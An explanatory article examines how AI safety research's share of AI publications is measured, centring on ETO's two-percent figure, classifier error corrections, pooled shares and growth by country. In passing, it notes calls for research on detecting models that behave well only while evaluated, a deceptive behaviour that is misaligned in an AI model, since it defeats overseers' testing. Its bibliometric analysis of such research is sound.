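# Safety and alignment papers as a share of all AI publications

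## What does it mean to measure safety's share of AI papers?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from behaving in unintended or harmful ways. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Other researchers study what goes on inside trained models (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, or look for ways to stop people from misusing them. The field has no settled boundary. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) described "AI safety" as a "fuzzy catch-all" for a range of problems and approaches.

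Several groups have estimated safety's share of AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put it at about two percent. Two 2026 counts of conference papers found higher shares. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found 6.4 percent for 2025, and the online post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gave 8.3 percent for 2026. Each figure describes a different body of papers, so they do not contradict one another.

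All of them are shares, and a share is a simple fraction:

share = N / D

Safety's share of AI papers is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all AI papers in the same collection and period. If a collection holds 1,000 AI papers from one year and 50 of them are about safety, the share is 5 percent. Anyone who computes the share has to decide what counts as safety, what counts as AI research and which years to include, and any of these decisions can make the result several times larger or smaller.

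### Why people want the number

Some writers treat a low share as a sign of neglect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) put the ratio at one safety paper for every fifty on general capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems better at their tasks. It cited this ratio in recommending that at least 30 percent of research scientists at AI labs work on reducing risk. The news site Semafor reported ETO's two percent figure in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which said the finding raised questions about public and private priorities. A low share alone does not establish neglect, because counting papers cannot show how much safety research would be enough.

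Others want to know whether the field is growing. In *AI safety*, an early attempt to describe the field quantitatively, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015. For this purpose, the trend in the share matters more than its size, so a somewhat arbitrary definition of safety does little harm if researchers apply it the same way every year.

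A third group of authors counts papers to find out which concerns dominate. Silva and Oduro suspected that the growth of safety research was causing harm to Black communities to be overlooked, so they compared safety with AI ethics. AI ethics is the study of harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for research on the mental effects of relying on AI, such as addiction and the loss of skills, and found 10 articles among about 18,000 from 2025. When the question is which of two topics gets more papers, D doesn't affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on where the authors drew the line between the topics.

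### What counts as safety

A narrow definition of safety research counts only work on aligning, interpreting, evaluating or securing highly capable AI systems, which are currently mostly large language models and the agents built on them. A broad definition also counts work on robustness, explainability, bias and reliability in any AI system, including models that sort photographs or score loan applications.

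A paper on training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests counts as safety research under both the narrow and broad definitions, but one on making an image classifier robust enough to noise to recognise a stop sign in a grainy picture counts only under the broad definition.

ETO calls its definition of safety "broad by design" because it wanted to include many plausible ideas of what safety is. It counts research focused on making AI systems do what their developers intend, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world use. Its rules of thumb list noisy input data, explainability and undesired bias alongside alignment with human values. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition. They wanted to study the idea of safety behind AI companies' own frameworks for dangerous capabilities, so they put the robustness of ordinary vision models in a separate class for reliability and classed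 most work on social bias as ethics.

Neither definition fully contains the other. ETO's rules make a public-policy paper less likely to count, even if it discusses AI safety, whereas Silva and Oduro count governance and policy as a safety category. Such papers are rare at the conferences they studied (28 of 2,182 safety papers), so the difference hardly affects their total. It could matter more in a collection with many policy journals.

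Two estimates for 2025 give a sense of how much the definition of safety can change its share. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the papers of leading machine learning and language-processing conferences for terms connected with a wide range of harms, including discrimination and factual error, and found a share of about 12 percent. That is nearly double what Silva and Oduro found at a largely overlapping set of conferences. The two teams also used different methods to find the papers, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

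### What counts as AI research

The denominator, the total number of AI papers, gets less attention than the definition of safety but matters as much. If the number of safety papers stays the same, halving the total doubles the share. Researchers have used three kinds of paper collection for the denominator.

The largest count of AI papers, D, draws on scholarly articles from every discipline and every sort of journal. ETO takes its count from the Merged Academic Corpus, which, according to ETO's *Documentation*, holds over 280 million articles from five sources, with duplicates removed. To find the AI papers, ETO trained models on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work and label it by subject, and then ran those models on the rest of the corpus. An article from a hospital that uses image recognition to read scans can therefore count as AI research. ETO's *Announcing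 Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on medical uses of AI from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10 percent of the total, which implies a D of around two million papers for the six years. If applied papers deal with safety less often than other AI papers do, including them lowers the share.

Even collections this large define AI differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of statistics on the field, counts only AI publications within computer science and found about 258,000 for 2024. ETO's total averages more than 300,000 a year, even though it includes earlier years with fewer publications.

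A second kind of collection consists of preprints, papers that authors post publicly, usually on arXiv, without having to pass peer review first. Preprints appear months before the journal or conference version, and they include work that reviewers later reject or that authors never submit anywhere. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) excludes preprints from its count because they lack peer review and because many authors post a paper on arXiv while they wait for a conference's decision, so a count of both sources may include the same work twice.

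The third kind contains only papers that the main AI conferences accepted. In machine learning, conferences have much of the standing that journals have in other sciences. The three that matter most here are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors submit a complete paper, other researchers review it, and the conference accepts between 20 and 30 percent of submissions into its main programme, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference, choose their papers separately, and counts of accepted papers usually omit them. Here D is small and consists mostly of research on AI methods, with few of the applied studies common in the general literature. The share also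 depends on reviewers' judgement, so it may rise because researchers wrote more about safety or because reviewers became more willing to accept safety papers.

A count can also be limited to particular institutions. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them, about 12 percent, as safety and reliability research. That share is six times ETO's figure, but it covers only generative AI research at those eleven organisations.

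### Which years

An annual share uses one year's papers, while a pooled share adds up the papers of several years before dividing. The pooled share is therefore an average of the annual shares, weighted by the number of papers in each year. Pooling smooths out chance variation when yearly numbers are small, but it can hide a trend. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, for example, the pooled share for 2019 to 2026 is 4.2 percent, while the annual shares run from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

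Data for the newest year are incomplete. ETO warns that recent publications take time to appear in its corpus, and the 2026 conference figure covers ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Missing papers always lower a raw count, but they distort safety's share only if safety papers are more or less likely than others to be missing.

### How a paper gets its label

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of papers, so every count depends on some way of sorting them automatically, usually by title and abstract.

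The oldest method is keyword search, which counts every paper that contains a term from a chosen list. This takes little work, and anyone with the list can repeat it, but many terms have more than one meaning. "Alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two medical images, and "bias" may be social or statistical. Toner and Acharya dropped "distributional shift", the problem of a model meeting data unlike its training data, from their list because researchers use the phrase across much of machine learning. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replaced "interpretability" with narrower phrases because the word alone brought in almost all of general machine learning. Adding up separate searches for each topic caused another error, since a paper that matched three topics was counted three times. A single combined search fixed this. Keyword lists also miss relevant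 papers that use different words.

A trained classifier is a model that learns to imitate human decisions. For its safety count, ETO had staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and mark each as relevant or not under its written definition. It used those judgements to develop a model, which it ran on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus. To check the definition, other researchers independently applied it to 256 of the articles and agreed with the first readers 75 percent of the time. A model's classifications cannot be much more certain than the human decisions it learned from, so ETO asks users to treat its numbers as estimates.

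The newest method is to give a large language model a written definition and have it classify each paper by its title and abstract. Silva and Oduro did this for 69,290 papers, placing each in exactly one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They preferred this method to keywords because a language model can use context to tell the two kinds of alignment apart. It also doesn't need thousands of hand-labeled examples. But researchers still have to define safety themselves. Silva and Oduro say that their models do not learn this from the data and that the definitions they supplied are their main design decision.

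The researchers tested the first round of sorting by giving a sample of papers to a second model from a different developer. With the sample weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep them, as either safety or ethics, or drop them. This is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake, and one of the researchers checked only the papers on which the models disagreed.

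Some researchers combine methods. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to filter the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Searching first means the model has fewer papers to process, but it excludes any paper that contains none of the terms.

### More safety papers, and more of everything else

Safety's share of AI papers changes by the growth factor of safety papers divided by that of all AI papers, so it rises only if safety papers grow faster. AI research as a whole has grown very fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold increase, though one of the five did not meet in 2014.

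Reports of growth often leave out the growth in the total number of papers. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose by 28.8 percent, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, and presents the rise as a sign of growing importance. Between the same two years, the total number of accepted papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's collection grew by 35 percent. The two sets of conferences may differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a topic can add many papers while its share stays flat or shrinks.

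The number of safety papers has grown faster than their share of all AI papers. ETO found that safety articles increased by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about two percent of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers increased 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers at the conferences they studied roughly tripled, so safety's share rose about 13-fold.

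## Where does the two percent figure come from?

The figure comes from ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard of research statistics that ETO launched in May 2023. ETO uses models to identify the AI articles in its corpus of scholarly articles, and then to identify the safety articles among those. Safety articles are so rare that even a small error rate at the second stage can change the result a great deal.

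### From the corpus to AI articles

The Merged Academic Corpus draws on The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and many articles appear in several of these. ETO treats two records as the same article if, for example, they share a title and a year, or an abstract and the authors' last names. It dates the article by the earliest year it finds. A paper posted on arXiv in December 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022 therefore counts once, towards 2021. Part of the data comes from commercial providers under licence, so ETO cannot publish the corpus, and outsiders cannot fully repeat the count.

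Four models identify the AI articles: one for AI in general and one each for computer vision, natural language processing and robotics. An article counts as AI research if any of the four flags it. The models use titles and abstracts, and ETO runs them only on articles from 2010 or later that have a title or abstract in English. Often the title is the only input, because 51 percent of the articles in the corpus have no abstract in any language. ETO does not say what share of AI articles lack one.

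The Almanac is restricted to English because ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals, which it attributes to Chinese policies. A Chinese article with an English abstract still counts, but ETO acknowledges that the Almanac leaves out a significant amount of the world's research. Safety's share of the missing articles could be higher or lower than two percent.

### What ETO's definition includes

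ETO wrote its own definition of the field because it found no journal, arXiv category or agreed standard that defined it. The definition refers to AI that works as intended with minimal adverse side effects, and a list of topics shows what this means in practice.

| Ordinarily counts | Ordinarily does not count, or is less likely to |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noisy data and unfamiliar conditions | General improvements in accuracy or efficiency |
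| Undesired bias in AI systems or their training data | Theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
| Explainability | Surveys of researchers and studies that count papers |
| Monitoring, control and testing of AI systems | AI used against safety problems in other fields, such as crime |
| Governance and training practices that affect how a system performs | Most public policy research |
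| AI systems that interact or coordinate well with people or other non-AI agents | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |

An article has to be mainly about one of the topics on the left. A short impact assessment in a paper on something else is not enough, and neither is indirect relevance. For example, ETO would exclude an article on a new training technique that makes models more accurate in general, even though the technique may also make them more robust. The side effects have to come directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count. ETO leaves out articles whose subject is unclear.

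Some of these rules exclude work that safety researchers value highly. ETO is less likely to count papers that mainly define questions for future research, so it might leave out the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Toner and Acharya describe that paper as an attempt to turn philosophical concerns about AI into technical problems that researchers could work on, and it was the second most cited work in a group of publications they found on AI risk. ETO is also less likely to count papers that emphasize better benchmark scores, as many papers on defending models against attacks do.

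Still, the definition is broad overall, because it includes robustness, explainability and bias, which are large topics with long histories among people who don't call themselves AI safety researchers.

### How the classifier learned the definition

The 2,806 articles that ETO's staff labelled by hand were few for training a model to sort more than a million. ETO therefore used a method called weak supervision, in which researchers write many simple rules, let the rules label a large set of articles imperfectly, and train a model on those labels. It went through these steps:

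1. ETO gathered articles that might be about safety. Some were AI articles from the corpus, and others came from recent conferences, workshops and online repositories with a connection to safety. Staff labelled these by hand.
2. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the whole set into 15 percent for development, 15 percent for validation and 70 percent for training.
3. Using the development set, it wrote 83 rules, known as labelling functions. Of these, 69 looked for words or patterns in the title, abstract or name of the journal or conference, or for a range of publication years. The other 14 depended on whether an article belonged to a group with similar wording.
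4. It kept only functions with a precision of at least 74 percent on the development set, meaning that at least 74 percent of the labels a function gave were correct.
5. It combined the functions' output into one "weak" label per article and trained a classifier on those labels, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions.
6. It compared the classifier's decisions with the staff's decisions on the validation set.

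The functions produced about five labels per article on average. They covered 99 percent of the development set and contradicted one another on 10.5 percent of it.

Rules of this kind suit some parts of the definition better than others. A search for "adversarial" will find papers about attacks on models, but it can't easily be used to determine whether the attacks are the main subject or whether the paper is a finished study or a research agenda. The classifier can apply ETO's exclusions only as far as the wording of titles and abstracts reveals them. The rules about publication years may also account for some of the change over time in ETO's counts, if they helped decide the articles' weak labels. ETO doesn't say how much weight those rules had.

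The vocabulary of safety research has also changed. ETO was using the classifier by February 2024 at the latest, and its log of major changes since then lists new data sources and subjects but no retraining of the safety model. ETO now identifies research on large language models and chip design by giving written instructions to one of Google's Gemini models, but it still uses the older classifier for safety. If recent papers use terms that were rare when ETO wrote its rules, the classifier may miss more of those papers.

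### How accurate the classifier is

On the validation set, 73.1 percent of the articles the classifier flagged were ones the staff had also judged to be about safety (its precision), and it flagged 79.8 percent of all the articles the staff had judged to be about safety (its recall).

These numbers come from a small sample. If ETO divided the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, about 420 of them were in the validation set. Roughly 130 of those were about safety, so the recall figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way from sampling alone.

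The staff's own judgements are also open to doubt. Other researchers agreed with them on only 75 percent of a sample. Two readers who each randomly labelled about 31 percent of the articles relevant would agree on about 57 percent of them. The actual agreement was better than chance, but it leaves many borderline articles with no settled answer to check the classifier against.

The 31 percent in that calculation is the rough share of the validation set that was about safety, which is why the validation results do not carry over to the whole corpus. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3 percent for safety articles and an average of 82.5 percent across safety and non-safety articles, so the score for non-safety articles was 88.7 percent. Only one mix of articles fits all these numbers, in which about 31 percent were about safety and the classifier wrongly flagged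 about 13 percent of the rest.

The rate of wrong flags must be far lower in the full corpus than in the hand-labelled set. A classifier that flagged 13 percent of ordinary AI articles would put safety's share above 13 percent, but ETO's count puts it at 2 percent. ETO probably chose the hand-labelled articles partly because they might be about safety, so the set would have contained many hard cases. A typical AI article, such as one on forecasting electricity demand, is much easier to reject.

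### How labelling errors change a small share

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some safety articles, which lowers the share, and it flags some articles on other subjects, which raises it. The share it reports is:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of non-safety articles that the classifier wrongly labels as safety research. Since nearly all AI articles are about other subjects, even a very low rate produces many false positives.

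Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 AI articles, or two percent. If its recall is 79.8 percent, as in ETO's validation set, and its false positive rate is 1 percent, then only 1,269 of the articles are about safety. The classifier finds 1,013 of these and wrongly flags 987 of the other 98,731. Almost half of the two percent is therefore errors, even though the classifier mislabels only 1 percent of the non-safety articles.

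Solving the equation for the true share gives a correction:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.798 − 0.01), or 1.27 percent. The next table gives the result for other false positive rates, with the same recall and 2,000 of 100,000 articles flagged.

| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged articles | Correctly flagged articles | True share |
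|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.25% | 245 | 1,755 | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 491 | 1,509 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 987 | 1,013 | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 1,490 | 510 | 0.6% |

If the false positive rate is about 0.4 percent, false positives and missed articles cancel out and the observed share is correct. The rate cannot be much above 2 percent, because false positives alone would then exceed the number of flagged articles. ETO warns that the model sometimes produces false positives but gives no rate for the whole corpus, so any rate between 0 and 2 percent is compatible with what it has published.

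The precision of 73.1 percent may not hold for the corpus, because precision depends on the mix of articles. If it did hold, the false positive rate would be about 0.55 percent and the true share about 1.8 percent, close to ETO's figure. Safety articles are much rarer in the corpus than in the validation set, which lowers precision, but the other articles are easier to reject, which raises it. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without checking, but reading a few hundred randomly chosen articles that the classifier had flagged would give a good estimate of precision. Recall would be harder to estimate, because if the true share were two percent, a random thousand of the articles the classifier had rejected would contain only about four safety articles.

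False positives can also make growth look smaller. If the true share doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the measured share would rise only from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, assuming a constant false positive rate of 1 percent and the same recall.

### The releases so far

ETO first drew wide attention to the two percent figure in April 2024. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that safety made up 2 percent of AI research and that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. It also estimated that the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315 percent over that period. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* puts the yearly number at about 1,800 at the start of the period and over 7,000 at the end. AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*.

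By December 2024, new records had slightly changed the numbers for the same period, to 31,270 safety articles and growth of 313 percent. ETO still gave the share as 2 percent. It counted 1,340,744 AI articles in total for those years, so the share before rounding was 2.3 percent.

In its 2025 update, which covered 2018 to 2023, ETO estimated about 45,000 safety articles and reported almost the same growth and share as before. It did not give the matching number of AI articles, but for 45,000 to be 2 percent, there would have to be 2.25 million, which is more than the Almanac's present total for the following, larger period. Unless later revisions removed many AI articles from the corpus, the share for 2018 to 2023 was closer to 2.5 percent than to 2.

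The current version covers 2019 to 2024. ETO announced it in 2026 with new figures for several topics but no new share for safety. The Almanac's country figures allow an estimate. On the safety page, 11,829 articles with American authors make up 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. On the page for AI as a whole, 459,932 articles with Chinese authors make up 25 percent, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles.

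| Period | Safety articles | All AI articles | Share ETO stated | Share from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 31,270 | 1,340,744 | 2% | 2.3% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | not stated | about 2% | probably 2.4% or more |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.84 million | none in the announcement | about 3% |

The last share is approximate. ETO rounds its country percentages, so the share could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.2 percent. Articles with no known country could also distort it if they are more common in one total than in the other. ETO's medical figures, which imply about two million AI articles, give a similar share of 2.8 percent.

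So "two percent" no longer describes ETO's own data, which now point to about three percent. The table is weak evidence of how fast the annual share changed, because each share pools six years and ETO changed its data sources in October 2025.

### How the figure spread

Semafor published the finding as an exclusive. It said that ETO had chosen a broad definition that went beyond existential risks. It also reported that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. As a case against alarm, it said that 30,000 papers in a few years sounds like a lot for such a young technology.

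DailyAI left out much of this when it covered the study. It wrote that the researchers had analysed over 260 million publications, but that was the size of the entire corpus, most of which is unrelated to AI. It also described the two percent as papers on "AI safety, ethics, robustness, or governance". ETO's definition excludes theoretical work on ethics, and most policy research is unlikely to meet it, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the two percent includes all work on the ethics and governance of AI.

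Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the most prominent use of the estimate in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that society was putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, and cited as evidence that "an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". The 25 authors, who included several of the best-known researchers in the field, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

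The sentence cites the Almanac's page on AI safety and Toner and Acharya's 2022 study. The page was accessed on 12 February 2024, before ETO's post and Semafor's report. Ashwin Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* article.

Toner and Acharya used a different method and a narrower definition, counting only technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having AI systems learn what people want instead of following a fixed objective). A keyword search found 42 candidate groups of papers linked by citations, and they cut these to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight groups contained 15,197 papers. Groups in which most papers were about AI contained over 1.9 million papers, so safety's share was 0.8 percent, which they reported as less than 1 percent.

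The researchers counted every paper in each group, even though some were not about safety. Their own estimates of the share that was relevant imply about 12,500 safety papers, or roughly 0.7 percent of AI publications. But they expected to have missed many relevant papers scattered through other groups, and called the study exploratory.

Neither source contains a figure of 3 percent. Bengio and colleagues do not explain their range, which may be a margin around ETO's estimate. The range is sensible, because correcting ETO's unrounded 2.3 percent for labelling errors gives a true share of 2.9 percent if the classifier makes no false positives and 1.1 percent if it wrongly flags 1.5 percent of other articles.

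ETO's broad definition strengthens the claim that few AI publications are about safety, because the share was only a few percent even with papers on noisy photographs and explainable loan decisions included. The definition also fits the article's aims better than one might expect, since Bengio and colleagues list robustness, interpretability and reducing bias among the areas that need more research.

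Their main subject, however, is extreme risk from advanced systems that act on their own. To address it, they want research on overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, testing for dangerous abilities, and detecting models that behave well only when they are being evaluated. ETO's figure does not show how much of the two percent dealt with these problems, and Toner and Acharya's study doesn't settle the question either. The largest group of papers in that study, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and much of the reward learning research in the study was about training robots.

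The figure is an even weaker basis for comparing safety research with work on making AI more powerful, because ETO divides by all AI articles, including applied studies that do little to advance AI in general. Safety's share would be larger if the total included only papers on safety and on making AI more capable. A share of papers also doesn't translate into a share of a budget, because one article may take a student a few months and another may cost a company millions of dollars in computing. The recommendation to spend a third of research budgets on safety therefore needs support from spending data, which neither source collected.

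## Did a steady two percent mean that safety gained no ground?

ETO's growth figures imply that safety research grew faster than the rest of the field, even though ETO put its share of AI research at 2 percent in 2024 and at about 2 percent again in 2025. Safety articles roughly quadrupled over each of the periods ETO studied. The figures imply that safety's annual share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, and it very probably rose between 2018 and 2023 as well.

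### How growth changes the share

Suppose that one year has N safety papers among D AI papers. By a later year, safety papers have grown by a proportion g and all AI papers by a proportion h, so the share is N(1 + g) / D(1 + h). Dividing this by the earlier share, N / D, gives:

later share / earlier share = (1 + g) / (1 + h)

The change in safety's share depends only on the growth rates of safety papers and of all AI papers, because the starting numbers cancel out. A rise of 312 percent means that the later year has 4.12 times as many safety papers. The share stays flat only if all AI papers also rise by 312 percent. If all AI papers only double, safety's share also roughly doubles, because 4.12 / 2 is 2.06.

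ETO found that safety articles rose by 315 percent from 2017 to 2022, while AI articles as a whole rose by 121 percent. Safety's annual share of AI articles therefore grew by a factor of 4.15 / 2.21, or about 1.88.

| Topic | Share of AI articles, 2017–2022 | Growth in articles, 2017 to 2022 | Change in annual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 32% | 121% | none |
| Robotics | 15% | 54% | down 30% |
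| Natural language processing | 11% | 104% | down 8% |
| AI safety | 2% | 315% | up 88% |

Computer vision is the topic that kept pace. Safety was the only one of the four whose share rose.

Safety's estimated share of AI articles rose from 1.4 percent in 2017 to 2.6 percent in 2022. DailyAI gives about 1,800 safety articles for 2017, and growth of 315 percent brings that to about 7,500 in 2022. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles over the six years. If their number grew by the same percentage each year, there were about 130,000 in 2017 and 287,000 in 2022. Assuming growth by the same number of articles each year instead gives almost the same shares (1.4 and 2.7 percent).

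The true rise could be larger than the measured one because of labelling errors. If ETO's classifier had wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of non-safety articles in both years, and found safety articles as reliably as it did in ETO's test, the true share would have grown about 2.4-fold.

### How fast AI research grew between 2018 and 2023

When ETO reported the 312 percent rise in safety articles between 2018 and 2023, it did not say how much AI research had grown over the same years, so that figure has to come from another source.

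According to Stanford HAI, AI publications increased from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. They grew by 6.3 percent in 2024, so there were about 243,000 in 2023, 138 percent more than in 2013. Safety articles grew by more than twice that percentage in only five years. Unless AI publications fell between 2013 and 2018, they grew by no more than 138 percent between 2018 and 2023. If they grew at an even rate throughout the decade, the five-year increase was about 54 percent.

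Stanford HAI and ETO define AI differently, however. Only ETO's total includes applied studies from outside computer science, and some of that work has grown quickly. ETO found that articles on medical uses of AI increased by 213 percent between 2019 and 2024. ETO's total may therefore have grown faster than Stanford HAI's.

The next table combines ETO's 312 percent rise in safety articles with several possible growth rates for the field.

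| Growth of all AI articles, 2018 to 2023 | Where the rate comes from | Safety's annual share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 312% | The rate needed for a flat share | 1.0 |
| 213% | ETO's medical AI articles, 2019 to 2024 | 1.3 |
| 138% | Stanford HAI's total, 2013 to 2023 | 1.7 |
| 121% | ETO's total, 2017 to 2022 | 1.9 |
| 54% | Stanford HAI's total, at an even rate over the decade | 2.7 |

The most plausible rate is ETO's own 121 percent, because it uses the same definition of AI and four of the five year-to-year changes it covers fall within 2018 to 2023. At that rate, safety's share would have risen by almost the same amount as it did from 2017 to 2022. Even if the whole field had grown as fast as medical AI, safety's share would have risen by about a third.

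Estimates of the total number of AI publications differ far more than this. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gave about 496,000 for 2021. Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024) gave just over 240,000 for 2022, up 1.1 percent from 2021, which puts the 2021 total at about the same level. Both editions used data on English and Chinese publications from CSET, ETO's parent centre, but CSET changed its sources and its method of identifying AI research between the two editions.

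A share computed with the first total would be about half of one computed with the second. Such changes affect growth rates less, as long as the first and last years come from the same edition. According to the 2024 edition, AI publications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022, while safety articles grew by a larger factor in only five years.

### Why the reported share hardly moved

ETO's two percent is a share pooled over six years, calculated for 2017 to 2022 and again for 2018 to 2023. The second period drops 2017 and adds 2023, but shares its other five years with the first.

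Suppose that AI research produces 200,000 articles every year, and that safety's annual share is exactly 2 percent from 2017 to 2022 and then doubles to 4 percent in 2023. The pooled share is 2 percent for the first period and 2.33 percent for the second:

(5 × 2% + 4%) / 6 = 2.33%

Both shares round to 2 percent. The annual share in 2023 would have to reach 5 percent to bring the pooled share to 2.5 percent. In a growing field, the newest year has more weight. If the number of AI articles had kept growing at its 2017–2022 rate, about 24 percent of those in the second period would date from 2023, and the pooled share would be 2.48 percent, which still rounds to 2.

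Even without the overlap, rounding could hide a rise of up to two thirds, because any share from 1.5 percent up to 2.5 percent rounds to 2 percent. ETO's totals for 2017 to 2022 gave 2.3 percent before rounding, which was already well into the upper half of that range.

### Estimating the share for 2023

The two totals also give a rough estimate of the number of safety articles in 2023. ETO counted about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022 and later about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The two periods share five years, so if the corpus and the classifier had not changed, 2023 would have had about 15,000 more safety articles than 2017. Adding the 1,800 articles from 2017 gives about 16,800 for 2023, more than twice the number for 2022.

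Turning this into a share requires the number of AI articles in 2023. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) has a yearly series based on CSET's data, but its world total sums the country figures, so an article with authors in three countries counts three times. Stanford HAI's 243,000 would give a share of about 7 percent, but it covers only computer science, while the safety articles come from every discipline. It is better to extend ETO's own total by one year at the earlier growth rate of about 17 percent, which gives about 336,000 AI articles and a safety share of 5 percent.

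The estimate of 16,800 safety articles in 2023 is probably too high. ETO reported 4.12 times as many safety articles in 2023 as in 2018, so the 2018 number would have been about 4,100, more than double that of 2017. If growth was even from 2017 to 2022, there would have been only about 2,400 safety articles in 2018 and 9,900 in 2023, for a share of 2.9 percent. But reaching 9,900 would have taken only the usual yearly growth of about a third, and ETO described an especially big jump in 2023. The share was therefore probably between 3 and 5 percent.

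The lower half of that range fits ETO's latest data better, since they imply a pooled share of about 3 percent for 2019 to 2024. If the share had been 5 percent in both 2023 and 2024, it would have had to average less than 2 percent over the other four years, but the earlier figures suggest an average of about 2.6 percent for 2018 to 2022.

### What revisions do to the estimate

The subtraction is unreliable because ETO continuously adds records for past years as well as the current one. Any articles dated 2018 to 2022 that ETO added between the two counts would be wrongly included in the 2023 estimate. About 28,000 of the 30,000 articles in the first count date from those five years, so a 10 percent addition to them would inflate the estimate by 2,800 articles.

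This kind of revision had begun by December 2024, when ETO's total for 2017 to 2022 was 31,270 safety articles. Using that total instead of the original 30,000 in the subtraction from 45,000 lowers the estimate for 2023 from 16,800 to about 15,500.

The corpus can also lose records. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reported in 2025 that dropping one commercial source, Web of Science, had removed about 7 percent of the corpus's publications. ETO found the loss fairly even across fields and regions, so shares should have changed little, but a difference between two totals is more sensitive to such a loss. Seven percent of 45,000 articles is 3,150, about a fifth of the 15,000 on which the estimate for 2023 depends.

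ETO also corrected many authors' affiliations in the same update, which lowered some countries' counts. Subtracting totals published before and after such changes can give badly wrong results, as with American authors. In its 2025 post, ETO attributed 30 percent of the 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500, to American organisations. The current figure for 2019 to 2024 is 11,829. Subtracting the older figure from the current one would mean that Americans published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, but ETO reports that their output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024.

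### Growth within countries

For each leading country, ETO's current data give the growth of safety articles and of all AI articles between 2019 and 2024. Both figures come from the same version of the corpus, so they can be compared without subtracting one edition from another. Nine countries appear in both the safety list and the overall AI list.

| Country | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles | Annual share multiplied by | Pooled share, 2019–2024 |
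|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 1.7 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 137% | 43% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 1.5 | 3.2% |
| France | 109% | 11% | 1.9 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | 2.0 | 1.6% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 | 1.2% |

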